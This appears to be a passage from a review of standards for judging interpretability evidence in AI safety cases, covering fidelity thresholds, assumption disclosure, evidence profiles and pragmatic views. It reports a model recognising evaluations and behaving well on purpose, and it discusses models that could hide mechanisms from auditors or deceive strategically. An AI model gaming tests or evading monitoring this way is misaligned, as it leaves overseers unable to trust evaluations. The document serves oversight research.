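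But a bad explanation can pass, as a random half of a network's layer did at 0.90. Asiaee accepts this and claims only that certification makes overclaiming harder. A bigger problem is how to choose the threshold. If the safety case depends on the explanation, the developer could derive a threshold from the risk they are willing to tolerate, but a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would require a fidelity of 0.9999. Hardly any published explanation of a language model comes close. A threshold of 0.90 is achievable, but it isn't derived from the risk.

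### Disclosure of identification assumptions

Lin and Liu want authors to explain why their result points to one mechanism and not another. Their protocol for research papers has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
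5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

The protocol's worked example is the Mary and John circuit, which rests on three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route to the answer, that patching does not activate a parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Under the protocol, Wang and colleagues would have had to test the first two. They did search for missing routes, and some subsets of heads revealed a large gap. They would therefore have had to list completeness as an assumption that failed its test and explain what the claim still meant without it.

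Lin and Liu borrow this norm of stating assumptions from econometrics. Economists still argue about whether a study has identified a cause, but they can criticise its stated assumptions. Interpretability researchers often discover an assumption only when it fails. Several groups attributed behaviours to individual sparse autoencoder features without stating their assumption that the features were the model's real units. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known which conclusions to reconsider.

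One objection is that authors will write boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist. Another objection is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that authors who avoid causal language are exempt. A developer can't use this exemption in a safety case, because a descriptive claim such as "This feature tends to be active during sabotage" doesn't support the conclusion that sabotage will always set off the monitor.

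An auditor could also comply with the protocol without running any further experiments. Lin and Liu's opening statement requires authors to "test or stress at least one core assumption", but the fourth requirement also accepts a statement of what would count against that assumption. A safety reviewer should insist on the stricter version. Even then, an auditor could comply while reporting that every assumption had failed, so a reviewer can use the disclosure to decide what to examine but not whether to accept the claim.

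### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose changing how researchers describe their experiments, while leaving most of the experiments unchanged. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They also want claims limited to what the evidence supports. The table adapts some of the gaps they describe.

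| What the auditor did | Supported wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour | "A circuit for this behaviour" | "The circuit for this behaviour" |
| Restored a component, and the behaviour returned | "This component is sufficient to restore the behaviour" | "The model needs this component" |
| Added a direction to the activations, and answers became more honest | "This direction makes answers more honest on these prompts" | "The model represents honesty here" |
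| Measured an effect on one set of prompts | "The effect holds on these prompts" | "The effect holds in general" |

This rule is probably the easiest to adopt because a reviewer can apply it to a finished report by crossing out a verb. Auditors can also use it to see which experiment would justify the stronger wording. For example, an auditor who has only restored a component could also remove it, as a practical step towards showing that it is necessary.

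A method may work well even if nobody can say exactly what it has identified, but it may also stop working when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues describe edits to a model's knowledge that reverted when the question was paraphrased, steering that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that failed when the data shifted. For safety-critical uses, they consider it unavoidable to ask "why something works, and when it will stop working". This seems right for a claim about deployment, where the inputs will differ from the test set.

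The rule's main weakness for release decisions is that it is qualitative. An IIA of 0.60 and an IIA of 0.99 are both evidence about interventions, and each supports some correctly worded claim. The reviewer still has to decide whether that claim is strong enough for the safety case.

### Quality criteria for evidence in safety cases

The proposals so far come from interpretability research, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started from safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, they reviewed 112 studies and developed templates that classify the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case. Mechanistic evidence is one of their seven kinds of evidence. Only six of the studies used it explicitly, and the reviewers inferred its use in four more.

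They found that safety cases often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without including a threshold or any account of how well the baseline was checked. Many also lack criteria for whether their evidence is good enough. The templates therefore require writers to declare any thresholds they use, the quality criteria for their evidence, and the changes that would trigger a new assessment. Five quality criteria apply to all evidence: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness.

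Under these criteria, a reviewer of a fidelity score would check whether the people who found the mechanism also chose the test, and whether the prompts resemble what users will send. The other proposals mostly ignore these questions. How recently the score was measured may matter most, since He and colleagues found that a swap score can fall sharply during training while the model's accuracy barely changes. A reviewer who took recency seriously would reject even a score of 99% if the developer had fine-tuned the model since the measurement.

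The criteria suit a safety case because assessors already ask similar questions about other evidence. But they are so general that a circuit could satisfy all five even if the auditor had never compared its score with that of a random circuit. However, Lee, Zhu and colleagues designed the templates to be combined and adapted, so a developer could add tests specific to interpretability.

The templates don't supply the thresholds either. In a worked example, an AI system replaces one of two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two humans, and the acceptance threshold was 5%. The template requires the writer to state the threshold, so anyone reviewing the safety case can challenge it, but someone still has to decide whether 5% is acceptable.

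### Evidence profiles for monitored features

Another 2026 proposal concerns features that a developer might use to monitor a model. Suppose researchers find a feature that seems to represent malicious planning of cyberattacks. It predicts such planning accurately, and adding or removing it changes the model's behaviour. Then someone notices that it is also active during ordinary vulnerability research and security competitions. The original experiments were sound, but the feature may represent something broader, such as long technical reasoning.

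The proposal is to report an "evidence profile" with three parts:

- **Signal quality:** whether the feature reliably distinguishes the behaviour from other behaviour.
- **Causal validation:** whether removing the feature stops the behaviour, and whether adding it produces the behaviour.
- **Specificity:** whether the intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact, and whether the feature responds to this concept and not to its neighbours.

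The profile ends with the strongest claim the evidence justifies. An auditor can call a feature that passes only the first part "a reliable detector", but shouldn't yet say that it influences the behaviour, let alone that it represents malicious planning.

Specificity is a useful additional criterion. If deception falls after an auditor removes a feature, the auditor may have removed deception or may have damaged the model's reasoning so badly that it can no longer deceive. A test of unrelated abilities could reveal the difference, but IIA and circuit faithfulness might not, because auditors usually measure them on the behaviour they are studying.

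No standard test of specificity exists, as the proposal acknowledges. An auditor can compare "malicious planning" with debugging, reverse engineering and malware analysis, but the right interpretation may be one that nobody considered. The profile at least records which alternatives the auditor tried. A developer could then run the missing comparisons, or use the feature as only one of several signals that can trigger an alarm.

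### Claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met ordinary scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism again on new runs and different data; and predictive, meaning that it lets us predict model behaviour we have not yet observed.

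They explain why all three are necessary using the example of a model that translates English into Spanish. The model translates "the doctor" as "el doctor", the masculine form, and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might therefore detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or men, in which case it isn't. Both interpretations are falsifiable, and both will hold up however often researchers repeat the experiment on similar data. They make different predictions only for a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

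The same problem affects refusal. Lee, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a refusal feature by training a sparse autoencoder on chat conversations. The feature did not generalise to ordinary web text, even though the model was the same.

They rate four families of methods against the three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
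| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets every standard. The table doesn't include circuits or causal abstraction, and rating individual claims would be more useful anyway. For example, the account of the Mary and John circuit does well on prediction because it led Wang and colleagues to expect the errors that repeating Mary's name caused. It does less well on reproducibility because repeated searches for the circuit find different connections.

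A developer might object that the standards don't specify how many predictions must succeed or how surprising they must be. Two rival explanations can also make the same correct prediction. Lee, Liu and colleagues partly answer this by asking for predictions that distinguish between explanations. For a safety case, this is a strong requirement and probably the right one, because the developer has to rely on the explanation for inputs that nobody has tested. But it doesn't set a point at which the reviewer can stop testing, since an explanation whose first ten predictions were correct may fail on the eleventh.

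### The pragmatic view

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to measure its progress with something close to a fidelity score. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed a model's activations with less error. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team explains that it couldn't tell what these improvements meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and the researchers didn't know how small the error needed to be.

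The team learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. They now think that even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models should be judged "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

One proposed criterion requires researchers to choose a task where success would change their minds about the problem they care about. It also requires them to try simple methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, steering or probing, and to use more complicated methods only if these fail.

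Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well on purpose. To suppress this recognition, Anthropic's researchers derived a steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

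This is a good argument against demanding a complete mechanism before using a method. Researchers could learn that the 0% was misleading without knowing how much of the model's test recognition the direction captured. The 8% is harder to interpret. The steering may have revealed how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, or it may have caused some of the bad behaviour by disrupting the model. Google DeepMind describes verifying that such a change is not a side effect as a "core difficulty". To rule out a side effect, researchers need to know what else the intervention changed, which is again a question about causal fidelity.

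The pragmatic view allows for causal evidence, because testing a mechanistic claim's prediction counts as a task. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers can check whether it does. The pragmatists reject pursuing a higher score as a goal in itself.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, identifies Goodhart's law as the main risk of using tasks as proxies, because the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to stop tracking what they care about. Google DeepMind had already raised this problem, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for flaws in its proxies and replace those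 that no longer work.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* takes a stricter position, arguing that researchers can't pursue understanding and performance side by side because "the metric one eats the other". This seems too pessimistic, since a task can require understanding, such as when auditors must work out a model's hidden objective. Joshi and colleagues raise the more serious objection that success on a task must rule out explanations that would fail in deployment.

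The pragmatic rule is especially hard to apply to absence claims, such as the claim that a model is not scheming. To score how well a method detects scheming, researchers need models that they know to be scheming, and at present these are mostly model organisms. The rule is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a tool helps with a known problem than to one who wants to show that there is no problem.

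### The limited-role view

Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever be reliable enough to base a safety argument on. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in September 2025, reported that Nanda saw no path to "deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking", and that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

The later Google DeepMind post gives some reasons to doubt that more ambitious interpretability work will succeed. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Self-repair makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long sequences of steps and use external tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. The team does not rule out success with more time and investment, and calls the work "one bet among several".

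If this view is right, a safety case should use evidence from a model's internals alongside behavioural tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. A developer would accept this evidence as corroboration at almost any level of fidelity, as long as the safety case would hold without it. No fidelity score would be high enough for the case to depend on it. Anthropic took a similar approach in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

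The safest way to use the interpretability evidence available now is as one of several layers in a safety case. A modest audit can lower the estimated chance of a flaw, and the argument doesn't fail if the explanation is wrong. But layers multiply the protection only if they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests could pass the behavioural evaluations and also keep the relevant internal mechanism inactive while researchers are looking for it.

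There may also be too few other layers. For two of the pathways to catastrophe in that report, Anthropic relied heavily on the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and rated its own monitoring as weak. A proponent of the limited-role view would reply that the developer should strengthen the monitoring or restrict the model, rather than try to compensate with a higher interpretability score. That is reasonable if the developer is willing to delay or limit the release.

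### One audit claim under every rule

Suppose an auditor reports that a model "implements refusal by first computing whether a request is harmful", and says where the model stores the result. The auditor used a linear map to find the site, then swapped its value between the requests in each of 1,000 pairs not used in the search. The model gave the predicted output 920 times, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.92. The auditor did not run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

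Even under the purely statistical rule, whether a claim passes can depend on how the auditor calculates the lower bound. Suppose the auditor had preregistered a threshold of 0.90 and committed to exactly 1,000 swaps, and the swaps were independent. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.904, so the claim passes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.043 and a lower bound of 0.877, so the claim fails.

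If the auditor wanted the freedom to stop at any time, they would need a confidence sequence. With the betting method, the auditor's capital has to reach 20 to reject a true score of 0.90. The best fixed bet for these results multiplies the capital by about 1.02222 after each success and by 0.8 after each failure, which gives

$$1.02222^{920} \times 0.8^{80} \approx 11$$

The claim is therefore not yet certified, unless the capital reached 20 earlier. At the same success rate, the auditor would need about 1,265 swaps in total.

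The table applies each rule to the claim.

| Rule | Verdict | What the auditor should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound of 0.90 | Depends on the interval | Run about 265 more swaps |
| Disclosure of assumptions | Not ready for review | State the assumptions, and test whether the search can find the same result in an untrained model |
| Matching claim to evidence | "Implements" is too strong | Write that swapping this value had the predicted effect on 92% of the tested pairs |
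| Safety-case quality criteria | Cannot be decided yet | Show that the test was independent, recent and representative of real use |
| Evidence profile | Supports an influence on refusal, but not the label "harmful" | Test other meanings, such as an alarming tone |
| Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Falsifiable, with the other two unknown | Repeat the search on new data, and predict which new attacks will work |
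| Pragmatic view | No verdict without a task | Compare it with a simple probe at predicting refusals |
| Limited-role view | Acceptable as corroboration only | Show that the safety case works without it |

The claim as the auditor wrote it does not clearly meet any of the rules. The rules differ mainly on what is missing, which matters because an auditor may have time for only one more experiment.

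Suppose the auditor runs the extra swaps and certifies a score of 0.90, then finds that the same search gets 0.88 on an untrained copy of the model. The certificate remains valid because the trained model's score hasn't changed. Under the disclosure rule, however, the claim is much weaker, because most of the score apparently comes from the search and not from anything the model learned. If the untrained copy scores 0.50 instead, this objection mostly goes away, although another mechanism could still fit equally well.

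The pragmatic and disclosure rules can conflict. Suppose a monitor built on this site predicts refusals better than any simpler method, but later tests suggest that the site affects the output only through a normally dormant pathway. A pragmatist could keep using the monitor because it works, while the disclosure rule would require the auditor to withdraw the claim about how the model refuses. Both could be right, because predicting refusals and explaining them are different uses of the same result.

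A higher score would settle very few of these disagreements. If the auditor had reported 0.99, certification at 0.90 would have been easy, but the wording would still be too strong, and it would still be unclear whether the site represents harm or an alarming tone. The linear map counts somewhat in the auditor's favour, since rotations could distinguish the right formula from the wrong one in networks whose algorithm was known. The untrained control is probably the best next experiment for this claim. It requires only one more search, and a bad result could seriously undermine the claim, whereas another 265 swaps would mostly make the estimate of about 0.92 more precise.
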